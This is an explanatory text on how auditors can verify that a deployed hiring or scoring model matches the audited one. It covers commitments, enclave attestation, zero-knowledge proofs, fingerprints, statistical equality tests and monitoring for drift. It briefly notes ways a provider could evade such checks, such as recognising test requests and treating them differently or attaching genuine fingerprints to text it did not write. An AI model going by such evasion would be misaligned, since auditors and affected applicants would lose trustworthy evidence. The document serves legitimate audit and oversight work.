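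The auditor can easily check the call centre's own scoring model by rerunning it. She puts the logged inputs for the year's 5,000 applications through the file she audited and compares the results with the logged scores. A small model gives the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so if the log has 0.58 where the audited file gives 0.63, something else produced the logged score. The check depends on the log being accurate, which she can test by asking some applicants for copies of what they sent and the reply they got.

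Rerunning works less well for the language model that the CV reader may be built on. The vendor may not have the model's weights, and even someone who has them may not get the same text twice from the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one large model on the same input gave 80 different answers, although the software was set to choose the most likely word each time. Researchers have developed other methods, of which the strongest need the most help from the provider. Many of these strongest methods start with a commitment.

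### Fixing the model with a hash

A commitment ties someone to a file without revealing it. The vendor can make one by publishing a hash of its model file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the vendor publishes the hash in March, it cannot later pass off another file as the March model. When the auditor hashes the file she receives in June, the result will not match the published hash if even one weight has changed from 0.310 to 0.311.

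Hashing alone does not hide a short secret. If the employer committed to its threshold by hashing "0.60", anyone could hash every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. The employer should instead hash the threshold together with a long random number, and reveal both when the commitment is checked.

A hash published before the audit lets everyone see that the vendor did not change the model to suit the auditor, but it does not show which model is in the server's memory. The other methods try to link the published hash to the model in memory.

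### An audit inside protected hardware

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypt its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change what is in it. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement about which software it loaded there, with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these features to connect an audit to the service that follows it. At the call centre, their method would work like this:

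1. The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect. It creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement that the key belongs to an enclave running that image. The vendor and the auditor check the signature and compare the image with the published one.
2. The vendor encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts her test code and test applications. Neither can read what the other sent.
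3. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result, such as an impact ratio of 0.84. The hardware signs a record that binds the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to this result, and the record goes into a public log.
4. When the screen goes into service, a new enclave fetches the record and hashes the model that the vendor loads. If the hash differs from the one in the record, the enclave stops.
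5. Each application goes in encrypted, and the score comes out with a signed statement that links the application, the score, the model and the audit result.

The employer could keep these statements and produce one in court years later, when the vendor may have deleted the model.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. It processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, whereas an ordinary graphics processor managed 202 with a less compressed version. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The prototype would be too slow and expensive for a busy chatbot, but the call centre could probably use it. If each application took 1,500 tokens, a year's applications would cost about $435 and occupy one machine for 47 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with a protected mode could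 reduce the cost to about five times the normal level.

The method also lets a provider prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model. The provider can then have the compressed model audited and serve the full one. Auditors should be wary of this when the claim is about selection rates, because Zhang and Chu found that compression can change how many people a model selects.

Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon for the prototype, and researchers have found flaws in such hardware. The parties can repeat the audit on hardware from a second maker and rely on whichever attestation they trust. That makes a false result less likely, but a flaw in either maker's hardware could then expose the model.

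*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. For each applicant, the agency would keep a signed record containing a hash of the submitted file, a hash of the cleaned-up text the model received, the identity of the model and scoring rules, the time and the output. Such a record would have helped the call-centre applicant whose foreign degree disappeared. An auditor could have checked the original CV and the cleaned-up text against their hashes, then seen that the degree was missing from the cleaned-up text.

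Bicakci's design does the cleaning outside the enclave, so the auditor would have to repeat that step to verify it. Bicakci also stresses that attestation does not prove that an evaluation is fair, because if a vendor loads a discriminatory model into an enclave, every rejected applicant will still get a valid attestation.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. The provider commits to its weights, runs the model on an input and produces a proof that the output came from running the committed model on that input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and learns nothing about them except that this statement is true.

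Many proof systems can check billions of multiplications without repeating them. They turn the calculation into claims about polynomials and test these claims at random points. Suppose someone claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 3x + 3. At x = 5 the left side is 42 and the right side is 43, so the claim is false. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of x. If the checker picks x at random from a billion numbers, a false claim like this has at most a 2 in a billion chance of passing. Real systems use much larger polynomials and far more numbers. The provider must also commit to its calculation before it learns which points the checker will test. For steps in a neural network that are not additions or multiplications, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

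These proofs have become much faster to produce. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical for commercial use. They cited an estimate, based on an older system, that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. In April 2026, Bicakci still thought they required too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. By November, Solberg had proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (*Sable*, 2026). The difference is partly because the older estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas Solberg proves the whole sequence at once.

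Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the calculation. A proof for a 4,096-token request takes up 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Each such proof costs about 6.4 cents, so proving a year of applications at the call centre would cost around $320.

The system has two limitations for auditors. Its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. The proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can round differently from one run to the next. On a standard collection of texts, this version's first choice for the next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. The provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version, and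 the auditor has to test that version for fairness.

Solberg compares this system with Anthropic's FlashProve, which does hide the weights. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights that uses 16 billion of them for each token, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof covers only one token. The system also does not check the random choices a model makes when it varies its answers. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to prove individual answers from commercial services without changing how those services run. Song reports 450 seconds of computing for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and has not finished the mathematical argument that the proofs do not reveal the provider's secrets.

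A provider that answers millions of requests a day would not want to prove each one. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an arrangement that takes less computation, in which the provider commits to every request and proves a random sample. They consider full zero-knowledge proofs most suitable for audits on demand, such as when a regulator requests evidence about particular decisions. Such a proof would suit the rejected applicant's case, because the vendor could prove that the committed model gave her 0.58 without revealing its weights. The proof would connect her score to the audited model only if the auditor had named the same commitment in the report.

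### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding errors

A provider unwilling to produce proofs might still attach a few bytes of evidence to each answer. While a language model processes text, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, and anyone with the same weights can recalculate them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fingerprint for comparing the original and recalculated activations. It tolerates differences in the last decimal place, which would completely change an ordinary hash.

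For every 32 tokens of output, the provider's software selects the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, since rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of 262,000. The checker feeds the finished text through her own copy of the model. This is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once.

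She compares her activations with the provider's. A computer stores a number as an exponent, which gives its size, and a string of digits, roughly like writing 812 as 8.12 × 10². In the usual number format, the fingerprint passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining values have nearly the same digits.

In tests on three models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that method's fixed limits too loose to detect smaller changes such as compression. Their fingerprint combines all the activations using random multipliers instead of selecting the largest, and it detected compression to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly from two tokens of output.

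Fingerprints of this kind show that the model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could take a passage from somewhere else, run it through the right model and attach genuine fingerprints. This would save no money, because the provider would still have to run the expensive model. The fingerprints are therefore good evidence that the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, but weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with an applicant's summary.

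Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness by checking the tokens themselves. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In the common method they study, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same noise and should pick the same token. In the experiments, they did so more than 98% of the time. When they pick different tokens, the checker looks at how close her totals for those two tokens are. Suppose her totals are 7.31 for "degree" and 7.30 for "diploma", and the provider's text has "diploma". Rounding could explain a difference that small, but probably not one between 7.31 and 4.90.

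Averaging these gaps over 300 tokens was enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the smallest sometimes went undetected when the provider and the checker used different hardware. The provider only has to share the seed, and even that is unnecessary if the customer asks for the most likely token every time, so anyone with a copy of the weights can already use this method. The vendor could use it if its CV reader relies on an open model that another company hosts.

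*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for closed models in which an auditor gets access once, before the service starts. For each model, she trains a small add-on that makes it use words from a secret list slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning for users. After that, she needs only the public summaries. She counts the listed words in them and checks whether the number is typical of the claimed model. This reliably detected models of a different family or size. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and a normal summary does not guarantee that the same model wrote the answer. The provider also has to agree to use the add-on.

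### What a customer can test alone

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own. Many providers will not agree to use them. But customers can send the service many prompts and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test.

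The test needs a measure of similarity, k, between two answers to the same question. Let p and p′ be two answers from the reference weights, and q and q′ two answers from the service. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = average of k(p, p′) + average of k(q, q′) − 2 × average of k(p, q)

If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, and the statistic is close to zero.

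Suppose the question is "Name this applicant's main skill in one word", and k is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. The reference model says "sales" six times out of ten and "support" four times. The service says "sales" nine times and "support" once. Of the 90 ordered pairs of reference answers, 42 match, or 0.467. Of the 90 pairs of service answers, 72 match, or 0.8. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each source, 58 match. The statistic is therefore

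0.467 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.107

To find out whether this could be chance, the customer shuffles the 20 answers, deals them into two groups of ten and calculates the statistic again. About 30% of possible deals give 0.107 or more, so ten answers from each source to one question don't show that the sources differ. If she collected 100 answers from each source and found the same proportions, the statistic would be 0.17, and shuffling would almost never produce a value that high. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this simple form of the test on an AI agent's choices between tools.

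Longer answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They gave the model 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia to continue, and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations were compression and watermarking, which adds a statistical mark to the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

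Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services differed from Meta's published weights more than a different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited, and the test flagged none of its services. The paper discloses this connection and states that nobody shared the work with any of the companies before publication.

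*Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* later found, however, that the test detected compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is no better than accusing one provider in twenty at random. It also found large differences between reputable companies' copies of the same model, apparently because they used different serving software. A customer relying on the test could therefore miss a swapped model or accuse an honest company.

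Closed models are even harder to check, because customers have no reference weights. Someone who buys a closed model through a reseller can compare it with the developer's own service, but that does not show that the developer is serving the model an auditor examined. The auditor could save a few thousand of the model's answers while she has access, so that customers or a regulator can compare them with the public service's answers later.

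### Allowing for authorised changes

A service can also differ from the reference in ways its contract allows. For example, a company might add a system prompt, switch off the model's extended reasoning or use an official compressed release. Zhou and colleagues define a service as honest about its model if the distribution of its answers stays within an agreed distance of the contracted model's. But a single distance is a poor way to separate permitted changes from forbidden ones.

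In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which read and edit software for their users, and found that some permitted settings changed an agent's behaviour more than a switch to an altered version of the model did. When an honest provider switched reasoning off, the test by Gao and colleagues wrongly indicated a different model every time. When Lu and colleagues used their own measurements to compare honest services with a single reference setting, the rate of false accusations rose with more evidence, from 24% with one batch of tasks to 37% with four.

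They write the permitted settings into the claim. The auditor collects reference data from the genuine model in each permitted setting, compares the service with all of them, and rejects the claim only if no single setting fits all the evidence. Suppose the contract permits settings A and B, and the auditor examines both how the agent works through tasks and how it answers separate test questions. For each she calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the provider is honest.

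| | Work on tasks | Test questions | Smaller p-value, doubled for two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Setting B | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The work on tasks fits setting A and the answers fit setting B, but neither setting fits both. Both final values are below 0.05, so she rejects the claim.

Lu and colleagues tested the method in 18 combinations of claimed model, agent software and tasks. Its false alarm rate was consistent with the 5% limit in all 18, compared with one for the test by Gao and colleagues. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, Lu and colleagues' method detected 97% of substitute models on average. Five of the eight claimed models were closed, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and the reference data for these five came from a commercial gateway.

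The method was least reliable when someone had blended the claimed model with a closely related one. Like any external test, it is also weaker if the provider can recognise the test requests and treat them differently. Lu and colleagues found that audit tasks drawn from real software projects were much harder to recognise than invented ones.

A contract can permit settings that differ in fairness. For example, the language model in the CV reader might summarise career gaps differently with reasoning on than with it off, which could change who passes the screen. If the contract permits both settings, CertClaim will accept either, so the auditor has to measure the impact ratio in both.

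### Proofs about training

A regulator may also want to know whether the model in use came from the code and data that the vendor described. In a proof of training, the vendor commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that running a declared training procedure on that dataset produces that model. If the vendor fixed its plan in advance, the proof is strong evidence of procedural regularity.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the proof has to cover every adjustment of the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier, so 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. It also cites a practical method for logistic regression, which would be enough for the call centre if its scoring model is of that type. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, which has been used to prove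 the training of an image classifier and a recommendation model. It can also be used to prove facts about hidden training data, for example in a copyright check.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use spot checks to reduce the computation needed for verification. In their setting, a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model, which means continuing to train an existing model on data the customer supplies. The company trains on ordinary hardware at nearly full speed. Its software divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and sends the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. Afterwards the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates them and checks that the results match the recorded ones, apart from small rounding differences. The customer can check the finished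 model's answers in the same way, to confirm that they come from the model that was trained.

How well this works depends on how much of the training the company altered. If it altered 5% of the blocks, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it altered a single block out of 1,000, the same check has a 6% chance of finding it. Spot checks will therefore probably catch a company that skipped much of the training to save money, but miss one small, deliberate change.

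Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model performs, without proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score on those data without revealing the weights. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times count only the main operations, on texts of 512 tokens. The auditor could use this method to compare the model's errors on applications from women and from men. The result would hold only for the applications she chose, and would not be evidence of the model's errors on applications from the people who actually apply.

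Even a complete proof of training cannot show that the employment records were true, or how many other candidate models the vendor trained. The vendor could try many random seeds before committing to one, unless the auditor or a public lottery chose the seed. For a scoring model that trains in seconds, letting the auditor retrain it in a secure room would be simpler than a proof. A proof becomes worthwhile when the law or a contract prevents her from seeing the data.

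### Comparing the methods

At the call centre, the auditor can hash the scoring model and rerun the year's log with existing technology. The CV reader is harder to check. If its language model is open, the vendor can check samples of the hosting company's output against the public weights. If the model is closed, the vendor can run statistical tests, or ask for attestation when it negotiates the contract.

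| Method | Who can use it | What it assumes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and rerun | An auditor with the model file and the log | The log is genuine, and the model gives repeatable results | Which model ran, if the log is false or results vary |
| Attestation by protected hardware | Customers and auditors, if the provider runs the service in an enclave | The hardware is sound, and somebody has inspected the software | That the test was a good one or the model is fair |
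| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Anyone who receives the proof, if the provider produces it | The cryptography is sound, and the audit covered the committed version | That the input was complete or the decision was right |
| Activation fingerprints | Someone with the weights, if the provider sends fingerprints | Honest rounding differences stay within known limits | That the model wrote the text |
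| Token check with a shared seed | Someone with the weights and the seed | The checker's software closely matches the provider's | Very small changes, if the hardware differs |
| Model equality testing | Any customer with reference weights or trusted answers | The service treats test questions like any others | Whether a difference is a permitted one |
| CertClaim | Customers and auditors with reference data for every permitted setting | The list of settings is complete, and the provider keeps to one during the audit | Whether the permitted settings are equally fair |
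| Proof of training | Regulators and customers, if the developer cooperates | The developer committed to the real dataset | That the records are true, or how many other models the developer tried |
| Proof of a test score | An auditor who chooses the test after the commitment | The test data suit the claim | How the model treats real applicants, or whether it is the one in use |

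## Recognising when an audit no longer describes the system

An auditor who confirms in June that the employer is using the model she examined can't rule out later changes. In July the vendor may retrain its scoring model, an engineer may move the service to cheaper hardware, or another company may retire the language model behind the CV reader. The audit will still be on the employer's website, and somebody has to decide whether it still describes the screening system.

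### Thirteen months of invented founders

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times to see how long its results lasted. Language models acting as venture capitalists read a short start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names suggested men and women of six origins, and each founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. Each model judged all 216 invented founders 25 times. The rounds, held in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, involved 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

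Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used.

Every model favoured founders from elite universities on the original pitch in every round, but by different amounts. GPT-4.1's average premium for an elite degree fell from about €17,000 to €13,000 in a year (0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations), and its preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would explain, but no single change was significant under the strictest test, which treats the 36 names as the sample instead of the thousands of calls. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium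 was 0.38 standard deviations, which makes it less likely that ordinary variation between runs explains the fall over the year.

An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have seen an improvement in DeepSeek's newer model. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. With the newer model, the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates rose to 33 percentage points.

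### A changed service or a replaced model

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can become outdated. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes something around it, such as the hardware, safety filter or default settings. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the name leads to a different model or to none. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hash of the weights in use would reveal product drift but not version drift.

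A customer who sees only a model's answers often can't tell what, if anything, has changed. Facchini does not know what changed in GPT-4.1, and there is no log of which model replied in the 2025 round. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks under the same model name. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved over the same period, but it had shifted nearly as much within a single run, so that model may simply be unstable. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, which is too few times to measure normal variation.

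Facchini also compared the notice that companies promise before retiring a model with the notice they gave.

| Company | Notice stated in its documents | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which closes in January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
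| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, though the company gave no reason in this case. None of the public contracts guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The promises are on web pages the companies can edit. Large customers may have private contracts with better terms.

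### Should auditors test classes of model?

Facchini concludes that the bias persists across a whole class of models, while evidence about one model becomes outdated. One proposed remedy is therefore to audit the class by testing for a bias across a provider's successive models. The third round supports the claim that the bias persists. Six models each judged six pitches, and the elite premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

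The evidence for this remedy is weaker than it looks. Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it was large and present in every model, so its persistence is weak evidence about biases in general. In one model, the preference for French names lasted less than a year. Facchini also settled on the theory after seeing the data from the first two rounds. The bias kept its direction but changed in size, and most standards depend on size. Even if the call centre knew that language models tend to favour one group, it would not know whether its own impact ratio was 0.78 or 0.82.

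A class audit would still be useful as a warning. If six language models undervalue foreign degrees, the auditor should test the seventh for that first, and the vendor would have difficulty claiming that the fault was unforeseeable. Good results for six models would be much weaker evidence about the seventh than bad ones. A class of models also has no owner who can answer for it, so the forum would still need evidence about the system that rejected the applicant.

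### The same weights with different arithmetic

Version drift can occur even when the weights are identical, so an auditor needs to know how much the rest of the set-up matters. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu tested one part of it by changing how the computer did the arithmetic while keeping the models, records and thresholds fixed. They used public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission.

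New arithmetic can change an applicant's decision only if her score is no further from the threshold than the amount by which the arithmetic shifts it. Switching a language model with 4 billion weights to a common faster format, which rounds numbers before multiplying them, changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 22 of the changed decisions were the same on both, so the choice of processor affected who got a different answer. Changes of this kind involved too few people to alter any of the 312 audit verdicts that Zhang and Chu had planned to check. One further verdict changed when they weighted the census records to represent the population, because a gap of 0.04999 rose to just over the limit of 0.05.

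Reduced-precision set-ups, which companies use to save money, changed 29 of the same 312 verdicts. Nearly half of these were only changes in how the models ranked. For comparison, retraining a small neural network with a new seed changed 6 of its 60 verdicts.

The clearest case is the compressed language model, with 24 billion weights, that selected 54% of people instead of 45% and passed a test its full-precision version had failed. The pass disappeared when both versions selected the same number of people, and Zhang and Chu give three more reasons for caution:

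- The 95% interval for the full-precision gap between the sexes ran from 0.043 to 0.070, on both sides of the limit of 0.05, so sampling error alone had left the original verdict open.
- The compressed version also used different serving software, so the difference cannot be put down to arithmetic alone.
- The model was guessing from Californian census records whether people had jobs, and nobody was hiring them. The tolerance of 0.05 was a diagnostic limit and not a legal standard.

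The paper concludes that a verdict can depend on the set-up, but does not claim that ordinary changes in precision routinely overturn audits. An employer can use the audited ratio to judge how much attention a hardware change deserves. If the ratio was 0.95 with a narrow interval, new hardware is unlikely to matter, but at 0.81 almost any change could matter.

### Which updates preserve an audited result

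Retraining can change far more decisions than rounding. Suppose that after an update a people in a group of n newly pass and b newly fail. The group's pass rate changes by (a − b)/n. With women as group 1 and men as group 2, the gap between their pass rates changes by

(a₂ − b₂)/n₂ − (a₁ − b₁)/n₁

An update preserves the gap between two groups' pass rates if both rates move by the same number of points, but it preserves the impact ratio (one rate divided by the other) if both change by the same percentage. If women's pass rate rises from 25% to 30% and men's from 33% to 38%, the gap is still 8 points but the ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.79. The auditor therefore has to specify the measure before anyone can call an update harmless.

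In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether an auditor could guarantee that a result would also hold for later models. Testing a random sample generally doesn't provide that guarantee. Suppose the auditor tests 200 of 400 women and 50 pass. The vendor then installs a new model that gives those 200 the same answers. If the new model can give the other 200 any answers, the women's overall pass rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%.

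The guarantee is possible when the auditor knows the type of model and the type is simple. For example, if the model passes everyone with at least a set number of years' experience, counted in whole years, two answers can be enough. If it passes someone with three years and rejects someone with two, the cutoff must be three, so any later model of this type that gives the same two answers will make the same decision about everyone. Yan and Zhang choose their questions so that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same gap. This can take more questions than measuring the gap once.

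Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that holding a vendor to such answers nearly forbids updates, because the answers needed to determine the gap nearly determine the whole model. In their approach, the vendor announces the class of models it may move to, and the auditor searches that class for models whose gap is close to the audited gap. They call these models the prospect class. Finding one is "weak" auditing, and finding all of them is "strong" auditing.

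The number of records needed grows with the flexibility of the announced class. Ajarra and Basu measure flexibility by the number of different patterns of treatment between the groups that models in the class can produce. If flexibility is unlimited, no finite number of records is enough. Real neural networks are finite, but the number required in theory may still exceed what an employer has. In a small experiment, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 records from COMPAS, their estimate of the gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points, a large error if the tolerance is 5 points.

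Even a member of the prospect class could treat the rejected applicant worse, because it has preserved only one figure on one population. For instance, it could pass more women overall but reject more carers. For a model as complicated as the CV reader, testing each update seems more practical than approving future updates in advance.

### Comparing the old version with the new

The natural test is to run both versions on the same applications. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) studied how often this gives the right answer about error rates. They simulated repeatedly updated models and compared each updated model with the frozen original on fresh records. In one setting they ran 2,000 audits, each using 1,250 records in each of ten periods, and counted a change only if it exceeded half a percentage point. One standard method for calculating the uncertainty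 interval gave 78 correct conclusions, 3 wrong ones and 1,919 inconclusive results. Another gave 376 correct and 43 wrong conclusions on the same data. Of those 43, 13 were that the gap had shrunk when it had not, or had shrunk too little to count.

A vendor could choose the method that makes its update look best, unless the audit plan already specifies the method and the smallest change that matters. Choosing a method involves a trade-off, because one that reaches more conclusions may also make more mistakes.

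An audit can also underestimate how much a gap between groups has grown, because it counts chance differences in either direction as positive. Suppose the old model treats two groups alike and the new one has a gap of 5 points. In samples of 500 and 2,000 people, the old model will appear to have a gap of about 2 points on average, so the audit will report an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten such periods makes the figure more precise but does not remove the error.

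Ceross and Zhu also want auditors to publish each group's rates. In an example with census records, updating narrowed the average gap in false positives between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people got worse. When they weighted the same records to represent the population, the gap widened.

### What to record, and when to look again

At the audit itself, the auditor should save enough for somebody else to repeat it:

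1. The hash of every file she can obtain, and for hosted models both the name the vendor requested and the name the service returned.
2. The threshold, the full text of the prompt, the number format, the serving software and the hardware.
3. The test applications, their scores and the test code, under restricted access because they contain personal data.
4. Each result with its interval and its distance from the limit.
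5. The changes that would reopen the audit, and the margin and method for judging them.

Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts' wording as the cause of GPT-4.1's shift because the 2025 and 2026 prompt files were identical, character for character.

With those records, the response to a change can start small.

| Event | First response | Full new audit if |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the scoring model or replaces the language model | Score the saved applications with both versions | The new version goes into service with changes beyond the margin, or the result is inconclusive |
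| Recruiters move the threshold | Recalculate pass rates from the logged scores | The claim no longer holds at the new threshold |
| New hardware, number format or serving software | Rescore the audit's applications | Any verdict changes, or many decisions do |
| The provider announces a retirement or redirect | Test the replacement before the date | As for a retrained model |
| An unexplained alarm | Ask the vendor and rescore | Nobody can explain it, or a verdict changes |
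| A different job advert or mix of applicants | Measure pass rates on recent applicants | The old test data no longer resemble them |

Zhang and Chu propose a stricter rule for technical changes, under which the audit stands only if rescoring reproduces every decision as well as the verdicts. That is right for an audit of one person's case, but it would reopen an audit of a yearly pass rate whenever the decision on a single borderline applicant changed. Rescoring is cheap in either case. Their 4-billion-weight model cost about $42 per million decisions on census records in the slower format, so 5,000 decisions would cost about 21 cents. CVs are longer and would cost more, but the bill would still be small.

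### Watching between audits

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect unannounced changes to hosted language models. It uses the probabilities of the most likely next words, which some services return along with the answer. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token back, and compared the average log probabilities over one set of 24 requests with those over the next 24. In laboratory tests, the method could detect even a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices it costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for hourly model equality testing.

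Researchers monitored 189 services from ten companies over just more than four months, most for only part of that time, and found 37 suspected changes. None was at OpenAI, and 34 affected models with public weights. The researchers could not confirm the changes. Two companies they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply.

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities their method needs to detect a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case of a user who sees only the answers. Both methods can give a reason to investigate, but neither identifies the cause. Chauvin and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it does not measure fairness.

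It would also miss a change the vendor made to its own prompt, because the test goes straight to the language model. The employer could catch such a change by sending 50 fixed, invented CVs through the whole screen each week and comparing the extracted fields and scores with the original ones. It should also log monthly pass rates for women and men, though with about 400 applicants a month only a large shift would stand out.

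### Contracting for notice

The employer doesn't control the scoring model, and the vendor may not control the language model, so the contract has to cover both. It could require the vendor to:

- list every model and outside service in the screen, and use fixed versions where a provider offers them;
- give 30 days' written notice of any change to weights, prompts, filters, number format or serving software;
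- run the old and new versions side by side during that period, and hand over both sets of scores;
- log which version scored each applicant;
- pass on a provider's announcement within one working day;
- report an urgent security fix within a day of making it, and test it afterwards.

A vendor that relies on Together AI cannot honestly promise 30 days' notice if Together AI may redirect requests after three. The vendor could host an open model itself, which Facchini notes would return control of changes to the organisation running it. Otherwise, the contract should specify what happens when notice is too short. The employer might stop automatic rejections until the comparison is complete. If that took a fortnight, recruiters would have about 200 applications to read. The employer also needs the right to refuse an update, withhold payment or leave without a penalty, or the vendor will have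 little reason to keep its promises.

Thirty days would be too short to measure the new version on new applicants, because only about 400 people would apply in that time. With the saved applications, the decision can be made before the switch and then checked against the following year's results.

### Yearly audits and audits triggered by change

A yearly audit, like the one New York requires, falls due on a date that nobody can dispute. It also catches changes in the applicants, which can alter pass rates even if the software stays the same. But a vendor can replace the model the day after the audit, and the employer can keep displaying the old result for most of a year. Chauvin and colleagues observed 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, 58% of services would change at least once between yearly audits. Rates differed widely between companies,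 so the figure for any one vendor could be much higher or lower.

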